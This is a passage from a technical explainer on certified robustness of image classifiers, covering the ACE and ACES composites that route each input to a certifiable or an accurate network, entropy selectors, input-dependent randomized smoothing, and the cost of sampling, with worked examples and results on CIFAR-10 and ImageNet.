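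Training on noisy images enlarges the compact regions but offsets only some of the shrinkage. Without this training, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68% at σ = 0.25, but only from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.00. With fifty copies at σ = 1.00, accuracy on the worst class fell to 3%.

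### Where the loss falls

Deterministic certificates are also much easier to get on some inputs than on others. Mao and colleagues took six networks, each trained with a different certified training method, and checked which of 10,000 handwritten digits each could certify. For l-infinity perturbations of size 0.1, all six certified 9,743 of the digits, compared with an expected 9,062 if their failures had been independent. No network certified 93 of the digits, when practically none would be expected under independence. At size 0.3, all six certified 9,180 digits against an expected 6,816, and none certified 452. How hard a digit is to certify seems to depend largely on the image, regardless of the training method.

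On CIFAR-10 at perturbation size 2/255, the best certified network classified 78.8% of test images correctly, including 64.4% with a certificate. On the remaining 35.6% of images, it was right only about 40% of the time. The ordinary network of the same architecture was 91.3% accurate overall, so it must have been right on at least 75% of those images. If a composite could use the certified network on the 64.4% and the ordinary network on the rest, its clean accuracy would be at least 91.3%.

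No real system can make this split exactly. It has no access to the true labels, so it cannot separate correct certified predictions from wrong ones, and it has to choose a network for an image that an attacker may already have changed. Composites assume that a system can come close enough to the ideal split that it loses accuracy mainly on inputs it can certify.

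## Sending each input to a certified or an accurate network

A system that splits inputs this way needs a network that can be certified, an accurate network, and a way to choose between them for each image. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021) proposed a composite with these parts, called ACE, in *Certify or Predict*.

The accurate network is the core network, K. It can be any image classifier, however large, and it needs no retraining. The certification network, C, is usually much smaller and comes from certified training. The selector, S, looks at the input x and returns 1 to use the certification network or 0 to use the core. The composite F is

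F(x) = S(x)·C(x) + (1 − S(x))·K(x), with S(x) equal to 0 or 1.

C(x) and K(x) are class numbers, and the formula gives C(x) when S(x) = 1 and K(x) when S(x) = 0. The selector must return exactly 0 or 1. If one network predicted cat (class 3 in CIFAR-10) and the other predicted ship (class 8), a selector value of 0.5 would give 5.5, which is not a class.

### When a routed prediction has a certificate

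A certificate for F at x has to show that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x), the set of inputs an attacker can reach from x. Certifying C alone is not enough, because a perturbation may change which network classifies the input. Suppose the selector sends a photograph of a cat to the certification network, which provably classifies it as "cat" under every permitted perturbation. An attacker may still find a perturbation that makes the selector return 0. The core network then classifies the input, and it may output "dog" even though the certificate for C still holds.

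ACE therefore needs two proofs:

1. S(x′) = 1 for every x′ in B(x).
2. C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in B(x).

Given both proofs, the first implies that F(x′) = 1·C(x′) + 0·K(x′) = C(x′) for any x′ in B(x). By the second, C(x′) = C(x), and C(x) = F(x) because x is also in B(x). So the composite's prediction cannot change within B(x).

The proof does not involve the core network K, so K can be as large and as fragile as one likes. The computation needed for certification depends only on the selector and the certification network. The selector is a two-class classifier, so any sound verifier for classifiers can be used on it, and a different verifier can be used on the certification network.

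If the selector's decision is certified up to one perturbation size and the certification network's predicted class up to another, the composite is certified up to the smaller of the two. For example, if the decision is certified up to 3/255 and the class up to 2/255, the composite is certified up to 2/255.

If both proofs succeed, the certificate is true, even if the selector routes other images badly. Sending a difficult image to the certification network may reduce the composite's clean accuracy, and sending an easy image to the core loses a certificate. The first proof is still necessary because it certifies the route. A similar cascade, which uses the certification network whenever it can certify the received image and the core otherwise, leaves the route uncertified.

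The need to prove the route also limits which inputs ACE can certify, and training cannot entirely remove this limit. Unless the selector sends every input to the same network, there is a boundary between the inputs it sends to C and those it sends to K. An attacker can change the route of any input within the permitted distance of that boundary, so ACE cannot certify that input even if C is perfectly robust there. A good selector puts this boundary where there are few images.

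### Inputs whose route can change

An input near the selector's boundary may still be robust, since the two networks may agree. F keeps class c on all of B(x) exactly when, for every x′ in B(x), C(x′) = c if S(x′) = 1 and K(x′) = c if S(x′) = 0. The properties a verifier must prove about C and K depend on what it can prove about the selector.

| What the verifier can prove about the selector on B(x) | What it must also prove for a certificate |
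|---|---|
| It always chooses C | C keeps its class |
| It always chooses K | K keeps its class |
| Neither | C and K each keep their class, and the class is the same |

The condition in the last row is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For example, if the attacker can set a single-pixel input anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and the selector returns 1 from 0.45 upwards, C needs to keep the class only on [0.45, 0.6], and K only on [0.4, 0.45). Dividing the threat model this way is easy with one pixel, but with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the selector's boundary can be a complicated surface, and the verifier would have to soundly enclose the region on each side before checking the two networks.

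Either way, part of the proof has to come from the core network, which is rarely possible. The evaluation in eth-sri's *ACE*, the public code for the design, tries to certify the core by default. The instructions recommend turning this off because the core networks have had no certified training and are typically quite large, so certifying them is usually neither feasible nor successful. In practice, only the case in the first row of the table yields certificates. If the core could be certified on a large share of inputs, there would be little reason to build the composite.

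### A separate network as the selector

According to Horváth and colleagues, Müller and colleagues considered two kinds of selector. One is a separate neural network trained to make the choice. It computes a score g(x) and sets S(x) = 1 when g(x) is above a threshold τ. To certify the route, the verifier computes a lower bound on g over all of B(x) and checks that this bound is above τ.

Suppose interval bound propagation has reached the last layer of this network, and the two remaining neurons have the intervals a in [0.9, 1.9] and b in [0, 2]. If g = a − 0.3b, then g is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. This bound certifies the route when τ = 0 but not when τ = 0.5, even if the unperturbed image has a score well above 0.5.

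The selector predicts how hard an input is to certify, so its training depends on the certification network. The code repository gives the following training order.

1. Train the core network, or take an existing one.
2. Train the certification network on bounds of its worst-case loss.
3. Start the selection network from a copy of the certification network, and train it for the selection task.

A direct way to label the training images for the last step is to run the finished certification network on them and assign 1 to each image it classifies correctly with a certificate and 0 to the rest. These labels are likely to be optimistic, because robust networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. A selector that learned them perfectly would send too many new images to the certification network. Raising τ partly corrects for this.

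The selector has to be certifiable too, so it makes sense to start it from a copy of the certification network, whose weights already keep interval bounds tight. An ordinary network might predict certification difficulty very well, but if its bounds are loose, its routing decisions can rarely be certified. By default, the selector also has the same architecture as the certification network, and the code has an option to retrain only the last layer. With that option, the two networks have identical hidden layers, so a verifier could bound these layers once and use the result for both proofs.

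The repository supports composites in which the certification network receives a lower-resolution image than the core, so it can be smaller and take less computation to certify. The threat model still applies to the full image, so the proof has to include the step that shrinks it. This is easy if that step averages blocks of pixels. If each pixel changes by at most 2/255, the average of any block also changes by at most 2/255, so the same l-infinity bound holds for the smaller image.

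### Interval and zonotope bounds

A verifier has to compute its bounds in a way that suits how the network was trained. The eth-sri code uses intervals (called boxes in the code) for networks trained with interval bound propagation, and zonotopes for networks trained with COLT.

A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared terms, such as s and t in the earlier example, that each range over [−1, 1]. A pixel in [0.4, 0.6] becomes 0.5 + 0.1s. In the example with the scores ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(x), the zonotope gives 0.6 + 0.1s and 0.5 + 0.1s. Their difference is exactly 0.1, so the zonotope certifies the prediction, which plain intervals failed to do.

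That example is easy because both neurons are certain to be positive. Neurons certain to be negative are also easy. If the sign is uncertain, with bounds l < 0 < u, the ReLU has a kink inside the range, so no single linear formula describes it. The usual zonotope method encloses it between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new term to cover the gap between them. For a neuron in [−1, 1], the slope is one half, and the output becomes half the input plus a value between 0 and 0.5. This allows outputs as low as −0.5, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Each neuron of uncertain sign loosens the bounds in this way.

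To train a network, COLT computes a region that encloses every point the perturbations can reach at a hidden layer, searches it for the point that raises the loss most, and trains the later layers on that point. It then repeats this at a deeper layer. The search can pick points that no real image produces, so training makes the network robust to some of the looseness in its own bounds. The code also includes an optional penalty on neurons whose sign is uncertain.

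ACE works with any of these methods, because a composite only requires sound bounds for the selector's decision and for the certification network's class. The repository also offers training with CROWN, which bounds a network by sloping lines, and with a mixture of CROWN and intervals.

### Entropy as the selector

The other selector needs no network of its own. It uses the certification network's confidence, measured by the entropy of its class probabilities p₁, …, p_m:

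H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m).

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 2.30. The selector returns 1 when H is at most a threshold θ, so the certification network classifies the inputs for which its output has low entropy, and the core network classifies the rest.

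To certify this route, a verifier has to show that the entropy H stays at or below θ throughout B(x), which requires a sound upper bound on H over B(x).

Suppose the verifier has shown that the leading class's score is always at least d above each of the others. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which makes each one proportional to the exponential of its score. The leader's probability is therefore at least

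q = 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^(−d)).

For a given leading probability, the entropy is highest when the other classes share the remainder equally. It also falls as the leading probability rises. So the entropy is never more than

−q log q − (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(m − 1)).

Suppose there are ten classes and θ = 0.4. If the top logit always leads by at least 5, then q ≈ 0.943 and the entropy is at most 0.34, which certifies the route. If it always leads by at least 4, then q ≈ 0.858 and the entropy bound is 0.72, which is too high to certify the route. The smallest lead that certifies it is about 4.8.

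The class is certified whenever the lead is above zero, so the entropy selector requires much more than the class certificate does. At thresholds below log 2, or about 0.69, a proof that the entropy stays under the threshold throughout B(x) also proves that the class stays the same, which makes a separate class certificate redundant. If the leading class could change somewhere in B(x), two classes would have to tie for the lead at some point on the way. Neither could then have a probability above one half, and the entropy would be at least log 2.

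The repository's code retrains the certification network for this double role with an entropy term added to the loss, typically with a weight of 0.5. The term is presumably meant to lower the entropy on images the network can certify and raise it on the others, since a threshold can separate the two groups only if their entropies differ.

### Why the separate network did better

Horváth and colleagues report that a separate selection network performs much better than the entropy threshold in the deterministic setting. They don't explain why, but the way the two selectors work suggests a few possible reasons.

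With the entropy selector, one set of weights has to classify the image, keep the bounds on the class scores tight, and produce an entropy that separates easy images from hard ones. Improving one of these may harm another. A separate selection network can use all its capacity for selection and leaves the certification network unchanged.

The entropy is also harder to bound than the separate network's single score, which is compared with a threshold. The entropy depends on all ten probabilities, so a loose interval on any score can make the bound too loose to be useful. A class can also be provably safe while its entropy is still far too high for selection, as the break-even lead of 4.8 shows. Certified training makes this harder if it keeps the weights small, because small weights tend to produce small leads.

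The smoothed version of ACE gives some indirect support to the explanation from bounds. Its verifier counts votes under noise and doesn't need to bound the entropy, and in this version the entropy threshold is the better selector. But the smoothed version differs in other ways too, and nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately.

### Counting clean and certified accuracy

Both accuracies of an ACE composite follow from four numbers, measured on unperturbed test inputs:

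- s, the selection rate, is the share of inputs that the selector sends to the certification network.
- a_C is the certification network's accuracy on those inputs.
- a_K is the core network's accuracy on the remaining inputs.
- v is the share of the inputs sent to the certification network that it gets right and for which both proofs succeed.

Then

clean accuracy = s·a_C + (1 − s)·a_K,

certified accuracy = s·v.

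The core network adds nothing to certified accuracy, so certified accuracy can't exceed the selection rate. It also can't exceed the certification network's own certified accuracy, because ACE requires both that network's certificate and a proof of the route.

Suppose the selector sends 40 of 100 test inputs to the certification network, which gets 38 of them right. Both proofs succeed for 30 of those 38. The core network gets 57 of the other 60 right. Then s = 0.4, a_C = 0.95, a_K = 0.95 and v = 0.75. Clean accuracy is (38 + 57)/100 = 95%, and certified accuracy is 30%.

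To see what the composite gains and loses, suppose one also runs each network on all 100 inputs. These further numbers are invented too.

| Number of inputs | The 40 sent to C | The 60 sent to K | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core network right | 39 | 57 | 96 |
| Certification network right | 38 | 33 | 71 |
| Certification network right, with its own certificate | 34 | 8 | 42 |
| Composite right | 38 | 57 | 95 |
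| Composite right, with a certificate | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The composite is 24 points more accurate than the certification network and only 1 point less accurate than the core, but it keeps only 30 of the 42 certificates that the certification network would have alone. Of the 12 it loses, eight are for inputs that the selector sent to the core, and four are for inputs that went to the certification network without a provable route.

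The certification network is right on 95% of the inputs it receives but on only 71% of all inputs, because the selector sends it the easy ones. Using the overall accuracies in the formula instead of the conditional ones would give 0.4 × 71% + 0.6 × 96% = 86%. This is the expected accuracy of a selector that ignores the image and sends a random 40% of inputs to the certification network. Its certified accuracy would be only 0.4 × 42%, or about 17%. The invented selector beats it by 9 points of clean accuracy and 13 points of certified accuracy.

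The formula also limits how much clean accuracy the composite can lose. The composite differs from the core only on the inputs sent to the certification network, so its accuracy is below the core's by s times the difference between the two networks' accuracies on those inputs. In the example this is 0.4 × (97.5% − 95%) = 1 point. The loss is at most s(1 − a_C), or 2 points here, which would occur if the core classified all of those inputs correctly. A certification network with poor overall accuracy is therefore acceptable, as long as the selector sends the inputs that network would misclassify to the core.

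The threshold sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and it can be changed after training. Lowering τ, or raising θ for the entropy selector, sends more inputs to the certification network. Inputs that were provably sent there before still are, so certified accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Clean accuracy usually falls as harder images start to reach the certification network, though it may not fall at every step, because that network may be right on an image that the core network gets wrong. At the extreme thresholds, the composite becomes either the core network or the certification network alone.

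### Testing the parts separately

The two accuracies depend only on what each component does with each image, so one can test the components separately and combine the results. eth-sri provides a script for this and notes that it gives the same clean and certified accuracies as a joint test. This saves a lot of computation when comparing several cores, since changing the core does not affect the certificates.

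Accuracy under attack cannot be computed in this way. Suppose one perturbation makes the selector choose the core, and a different perturbation makes the core wrong. Testing the selector and the core separately would count the image as broken, but an attacker needs one perturbation that does both, and there may not be one. The script therefore gives two estimates, one based on whether an attack reached a component and the other on whether the bounds leave the component reachable. According to the instructions, both are approximate lower bounds on the accuracy under attack and typically underestimate it by a notable margin.

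These estimates are hard to compare with other results because they are neither upper bounds on true robust accuracy, as ordinary empirical robust accuracy is, nor certified lower bounds. Testing the components separately can count an image as broken without finding a perturbation that breaks the composite, so the estimate may be too low. The attacks on each component may also miss perturbations that work, which would make it too high. Only a joint attack on the whole composite gives a valid upper bound.

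### Results on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Müller and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5% on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of size 2/255. They were the first to combine such high clean accuracy on this benchmark with a substantial number of certificates. Earlier certified defences lost far more clean accuracy for a similar certified accuracy.

By the accounting rules, at least 27.5% of the test images must have gone to the certification network. On the other 72.5%, which the composite misclassified or did not certify, it was right (90.1 − 27.5)/72.5 = 86% of the time. The best certified network of Mao and colleagues was right on only about 40% of the corresponding images. The two groups differ, and ACE's contains many easy images that a stronger certification network would have certified. Still, most of the difference in clean accuracy between the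 two systems comes from uncertified images, where the composite can use its core network.

ACE is 11.3 points ahead of the same certified network on clean accuracy but 36.9 points behind on certified accuracy. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ACE, because Mao and colleagues published four years later and used better training methods. ACE accepts any certified network, so a newer one could replace the 2021 component. The composite would still fall short of the ideal split, because its selector would make mistakes and the verifier would fail to prove some of the selector's correct choices.

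With 90.1% clean accuracy and guarantees on 27.5% of the images, ACE suits someone who would otherwise deploy an ordinary network, since it adds those guarantees possibly with only a small loss of accuracy. A certified network on its own is the better choice when most inputs need guarantees, even though its clean accuracy is lower.

A larger core can raise clean accuracy further, but it cannot add certificates. Those have to come from a selector and a certification network small enough for deterministic methods, and Horváth and colleagues note that this size limit severely restricts performance on harder tasks.

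## Routing inputs with randomized smoothing

ACE's selector and certification network must be small enough for deterministic bounds. Randomized smoothing has no such limit, because it only counts a network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Horváth and colleagues therefore designed ACES, a version of ACE that smooths both the selector and the certification network. ACES uses ACE's formula for the composite's output F(x), with the smoothed components S̄ and C̄ in place of S and C.

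The core network classifies the image once, without noise. It supplies no certificates, so smoothing it would lower accuracy for no gain. It can also be very large, since one pass through it takes little time compared with the 100,000 or more passes that smoothing needs. The certificates cover l2 perturbations, as is usual with Gaussian noise.

### The certification algorithm

ACES applies the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues twice, once for the route and once for the class.

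1. Run the selector and the certification network on 100 noisy copies each. Take the selector's more frequent choice and the certification network's most frequent class as candidates.
2. Run both again on 100,000 fresh copies each, and count the votes for the two candidates.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound pS on the probability of the candidate choice, and a lower confidence bound pA on the probability of the candidate class. Each bound may be wrong with probability at most α/2.

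Call a vote settled if its lower bound is above one half. The output then depends on which votes are settled.

| Votes | Output | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| The selector settles on the certification network, and the class vote is settled | The certification network's class | σΦ⁻¹(min(pA, pS)) |
| The selector settles on the core | The core network's class | 0 |
| The selector is undecided, and the class vote settles on the core network's class | The class both networks give | 0 |
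| Anything else | Abstain | 0 |

The third row covers close votes. Suppose the certification network gets 50.1% of the votes from the noisy copies. Even 100,000 copies are too few to establish reliably that the true share is above one half, so S̄(x) remains unknown. If both networks classify the image as "cat", F(x) is "cat" either way, but the radius is zero because a small perturbation might change the core network's class. If the networks disagree, ACES abstains.

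ACES also abstains when the selector chooses the certification network but the class vote is too close. Using the core network's prediction instead could violate a certificate, because F(x) is C̄(x) by definition in this case and the core network may predict a different class. For example, a nearby image may have a certificate for "cat" that covers this one, while the core network predicts "dog".

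### Why the smaller radius counts

If the selector vote is settled, S̄ keeps choosing the certification network for every perturbation shorter than R_S = σΦ⁻¹(pS). If the class vote is settled, C̄ keeps its class for every perturbation shorter than R_C = σΦ⁻¹(pA). As in ACE, the composite's certificate needs both guarantees, so its radius is the smaller of the two. Because both votes use the same σ, this radius equals σΦ⁻¹(min(pS, pA)).

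With σ = 0.5, pS = 0.9 and pA = 0.99, the route is certified up to a radius of 0.64 and the class up to 1.16. The composite's certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.64.

The certificate can be false only if at least one of the two confidence bounds is wrong. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, α/2 + α/2 = α. This holds even if the failures are not independent, which matters here because the selector may rely on the same network as the class vote.

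Halving the error probability reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all 100,000 votes agree, the largest possible radius falls from about 3.81σ to 3.79σ, a loss of about 0.01 at σ = 0.5.

### The entropy threshold

Smoothing a selector requires a rule that returns 0 or 1 for each noisy copy. Horváth and colleagues mostly use entropy, which did better than a separate selection network in their tests. A copy counts as a vote for the certification network if the entropy of that network's class probabilities is at most θ. The base of the logarithm is the number of classes, so the entropy lies between 0 and 1. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, θ = 0.1 is almost exactly the entropy of an even split between two classes.

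S̄ selects the certification network when more than half of the copies have entropy at or below θ, which amounts to comparing the median entropy with the threshold. Horváth and colleagues found that the share of images with a correct certificate at radius 3.0 drops quickly as median entropy rises. Some certifiable images are still sent to the core network.

In the deterministic version, a proof that the entropy stays low enough also certifies the class, but this does not hold under smoothing. Suppose the certification network is very confident on every noisy copy of an image but predicts "cat" on 60% of them and "dog" on the other 40%. Every copy then votes to use the certification network, yet at σ = 0.5 the class has a certified radius of only about 0.13. ACES needs the separate class vote for such images.

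An evaluator can change the threshold θ after training without rerunning any network. The predicted class and entropy for each noisy copy do not depend on θ, so the evaluator can store them and, for any new θ, recount how many entropies fall below it. One run therefore gives the whole range of trade-offs, from the core network alone at θ = 0 to the certification network alone at θ = 1. Horváth and colleagues evaluated more than 100 thresholds this way.

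An operator still has to fix one threshold θ for all inputs in advance. Picking the θ with the largest radius for each image would make θ depend on the input, so an attacker might be able to change θ.

### Results on ImageNet

For their main experiment, Horváth and colleagues used a ResNet50 as the certification network and a pretrained EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, as the core. They trained the ResNet50 on noisy images with a penalty for predictions that differ between noisy copies of the same image. The noise level was σ = 0.5, and they tested on every hundredth ImageNet test image, 500 in all. The last column gives the share of images that are provably routed to the certification network under any perturbation up to radius 1.0.

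| θ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Route certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 34.6% | 97.4% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% | 100.0% |

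Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy and certifies 28.2% of the images at radius 1.0, two thirds of what the certification network can certify alone. Going from θ = 0.3 to θ = 1.0 loses another 11.6 points of clean accuracy but adds only 3 points of certified accuracy, because by then the selector is mostly adding images that the certification network cannot certify. As the last column shows, about 89% of the images with a certified route also have a correct certified class at θ = 0.1, compared with 42% at θ = 1.0.

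Horváth and colleagues also list a certified accuracy of 80.0% at radius zero for θ = 0.1. That figure includes the core network's answers, which have no guarantee, so it is another measurement of clean accuracy.

Each of the 500 images counts for 0.2 points. The standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/500), so the 95% margins are about ±3.5 points for 80.0%, ±3.9 for 28.2%, and ±4.3 for 57.2% and 42.2%. These margins apply when comparing ACES with a system tested on other images. Comparisons between rows of the table are more reliable because every row uses the same images. Raising θ can only add certificates, so the 14-point increase from θ = 0.1 to θ = 1.0 means that 70 images gained a certificate. At radius 1.0, the results for θ = 0.6 and θ = 1.0 differ by one image.

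False certificates add much less uncertainty, since with α = 0.001 one expects at most half of one among 500 images.

ACES still requires choosing a noise level as well as a threshold. The next table compares three ACES models from the same experiments, each with a clean accuracy of about 80%.

| σ | θ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
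| 0.25 | 0.1 | 80.4% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 81.8% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 13.2% |

With more noise, the smoothed classifier can certify inputs at larger radii but certifies fewer at small radii, so the best noise level σ depends on the target radius.

Models with the same average certified radius (ACR) can certify different shares of images at a given radius. Horváth and colleagues report that ACES gains 15.8 points of clean accuracy over a single smoothed network at the same ACR. The nearest entries in their results, both with an ACR of 0.800, are the σ = 0.5 network alone, with 57.2% clean accuracy, and ACES at σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.4, with 72.8%. At radius 1.0, however, the single network certifies 42.2% of the images and ACES only 28.2%. ACES reaches the same average because it still certifies 20.2% at radius 2.0,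 where the single network certifies none.

### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues used a ResNet110 as the certification network and LaNet as the core network. LaNet classified 99.0% of their 500 test images correctly. With σ = 0.25 and ordinary training on noisy images, θ = 0.1 gave 98.0% clean accuracy and 18.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Raising θ to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy to 90.4% and raised certified accuracy to 35.8%. The certification network alone had 77.8% clean accuracy and 42.8% certified accuracy.

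Accuracy also depends on how the certification network is trained. SmoothADV, which trains on noisy images that an attack has also perturbed, gave 97.4% clean accuracy and 29.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with θ = 0.3. Ordinary noise training gave 96.4% and 24.8% with θ = 0.2.

Horváth and colleagues also tested a simpler way to trade accuracy for robustness, by training a single network at one noise level and smoothing it at another. These networks came close to ACES only when the two levels matched, so covering the same range of trade-offs without a composite would take many separately trained networks.

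### A separate noise level for each input

Instead of choosing a network, a selector can choose the noise level. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) motivates this by noting that an image close to the base classifier's decision boundary may keep its correct class only if the noise is small, while an image far from the boundary can tolerate much more noise and get a larger certified radius.

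Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that the ordinary radius formula does not give justified certificates when the noise level σ(x) is chosen separately for each image. The formula compares the votes at x and at a nearby input x′ under the same noise. If the rule picks a different σ at x′, the system uses a different smoothed classifier there, and the certificate does not cover it.

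This failure can occur with a single pixel, assuming its value is unbounded. Suppose the base classifier returns "dog" between 0 and 0.6 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0, the rule sets σ = 1, and about 77% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat", which gives a certified radius of 0.75. At x′ = 0.3, the rule sets σ = 0.25, and 77% of the copies land between 0 and 0.6, so the prediction is "dog". The certificate at x is therefore false, because x′ is only 0.3 away. With σ = 1 at both points, the prediction at x′ would also have been "cat", with about 76% of the votes.

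Even slight changes in σ are a problem in high dimensions, which Súkeník and colleagues describe as a curse of dimensionality. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.50, with a standard deviation of only 0.35, and about 28.8 at σ = 0.52. The noisy copies at the two levels therefore lie in nearly separate shells, and a worst-case base classifier could assign a different class to each shell. As a result, a proof that covers any base classifier works only if σ varies very slowly. Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method within this limit, but according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, it brought no notable gain in certified accuracy over a fixed σ.

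### Certifying the choice of noise level

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by proving that σ does not change near the image. If σ(x′) = σ(x) for every x′ within distance R_σ of x, the system uses a single noise level inside that ball, so the ordinary certificate applies there. The class is then certified up to the smaller of R_σ and the ordinary radius, however much σ varies outside the ball.

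Earlier methods made σ constant by storing regions of the input space as test images arrived, so the answer for one image depends on the images before it, and the system can't process images in parallel. Sun and colleagues instead use a second smoothed classifier whose classes are noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This classifier votes under its own fixed noise and has a certified radius of R_σ. The image classifier then votes under the chosen noise level. As in ACES, each vote gets an error probability of α/2, and the final radius is the smaller of R_σ and the image classifier's certified radius.

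To train the noise chooser, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. They then convert the certified radii into soft labels, which put more weight on the best level when a wrong choice would lose more radius. For example, if the radii at the three levels are 0.0, 1.6 and 0.0, the best level gets 71% of the weight, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%.

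The ImageNet results cover smoothing at two fixed noise levels and Multiscale, an earlier method that uses the largest noise level yielding a certificate. All the systems use a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy of the input before classifying it. The percentages are certified accuracies at each l2 radius.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
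| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the improvement over Multiscale, which is 7 points at radius 1.0, but dual smoothing compares less well with fixed noise. The fixed σ = 0.5 classifier, without fine-tuning, beats both versions of dual smoothing at every listed radius up to 1.5, and the σ = 1.0 classifier beats them at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, fixed σ = 0.5 also does better at radius 0.5, certifying 49.5% of the images compared with 45.3% for fine-tuned dual smoothing.

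A perfect chooser would match or beat every fixed noise level at every radius, because it could always pick the level with the largest correct certificate. The shortfall therefore comes almost entirely from wrong choices and from choices that the system cannot certify to a large enough radius. Dual smoothing is useful when one system needs certificates at both small and large radii, but if only a single radius matters, a fixed noise level suited to that radius is better.

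*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses differential privacy to certify robustness to l-infinity perturbations. Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a noisy computation's output can change when its input changes. These limits can be combined over several steps, even when a later step depends on the noisy result of an earlier one. The system's choice may therefore change inside the certified radius, as long as the proof accounts for the effect of that change.

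### What sampling costs

Horváth and colleagues took 23.8 hours to run certification and prediction on the 500 ImageNet images with one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image. The 500 CIFAR-10 images took 10.8 hours. Both times include evaluating all the thresholds. At the same speed, all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take 99 days. Routing an image to the core network does not avoid this computation, because the selector's votes have to be counted first.

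Choosing the noise level requires another vote, which takes more time. Using 10,000 noisy copies on a newer graphics card, Sun and colleagues found that dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

Many images need fewer copies. Certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 0.5 only requires showing that the leading class has more than 84.1% of the votes. If its true share is 99%, a few dozen copies are often enough. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore set the number of copies separately for each input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies how few copies are needed to decide whether an input is robust at a given radius.

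Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every batch and stopping as soon as it is high enough is not valid, because each check is another chance to pass by luck and the total error probability can exceed α. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score that remains valid whenever it is checked. In the example above, the score starts at 1. Each vote for the leading class multiplies it by 0.99/0.841, or about 1.18, and each other vote multiplies it by 0.01/0.159, or about 0.063. If the true share is 84.1% or less, the expected score never rises, and the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The test can therefore stop and certify at α = 0.001 as soon as the score reaches 1,000, which takes 43 copies if every vote agrees. Each dissenting vote adds about 17 more.

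The 0.99 in this calculation is a guess at the true share. A bad guess wastes samples but doesn't make the certificate unsound. In *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) train a small model to make such guesses for each image. They report that their sequential test needs 20 times fewer samples than traditional methods, with similar certification performance. Their method also lets an operator use more samples on the images where a mistake would matter most. It keeps a guarantee for each input, unlike the marginal certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues.

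*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function and calculates how the noise would spread through that function, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The calculation relies on this approximation, whereas a sequential test counts the network's actual votes.

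A sequential test would fit into ACES without changing the union bound, with one test for the route and one for the class, each at α/2. If the route vote selected the core network early, the system could skip the class vote. However, a test that stops at a chosen radius does not find the largest radius it could have certified.

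## When combining valid certificates gives a false one

ACE and ACES lose some certificates because each certificate must cover the selector's choice as well as the class. Dropping the selector and using whichever network can certify the image removes that requirement, but the resulting certificate can be false of the combination even though it is true of the network it came from.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the property that such a combination needs. The paper treats each network and its verifier as one function that takes an input and returns a class and whether that class is certified at size ε. A combination rule preserves soundness if the combination is sound whenever all the networks in it are sound. When a sound combination certifies an input, it must return the same class for every input within ε, including those it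 does not certify.

### How a cascade goes wrong

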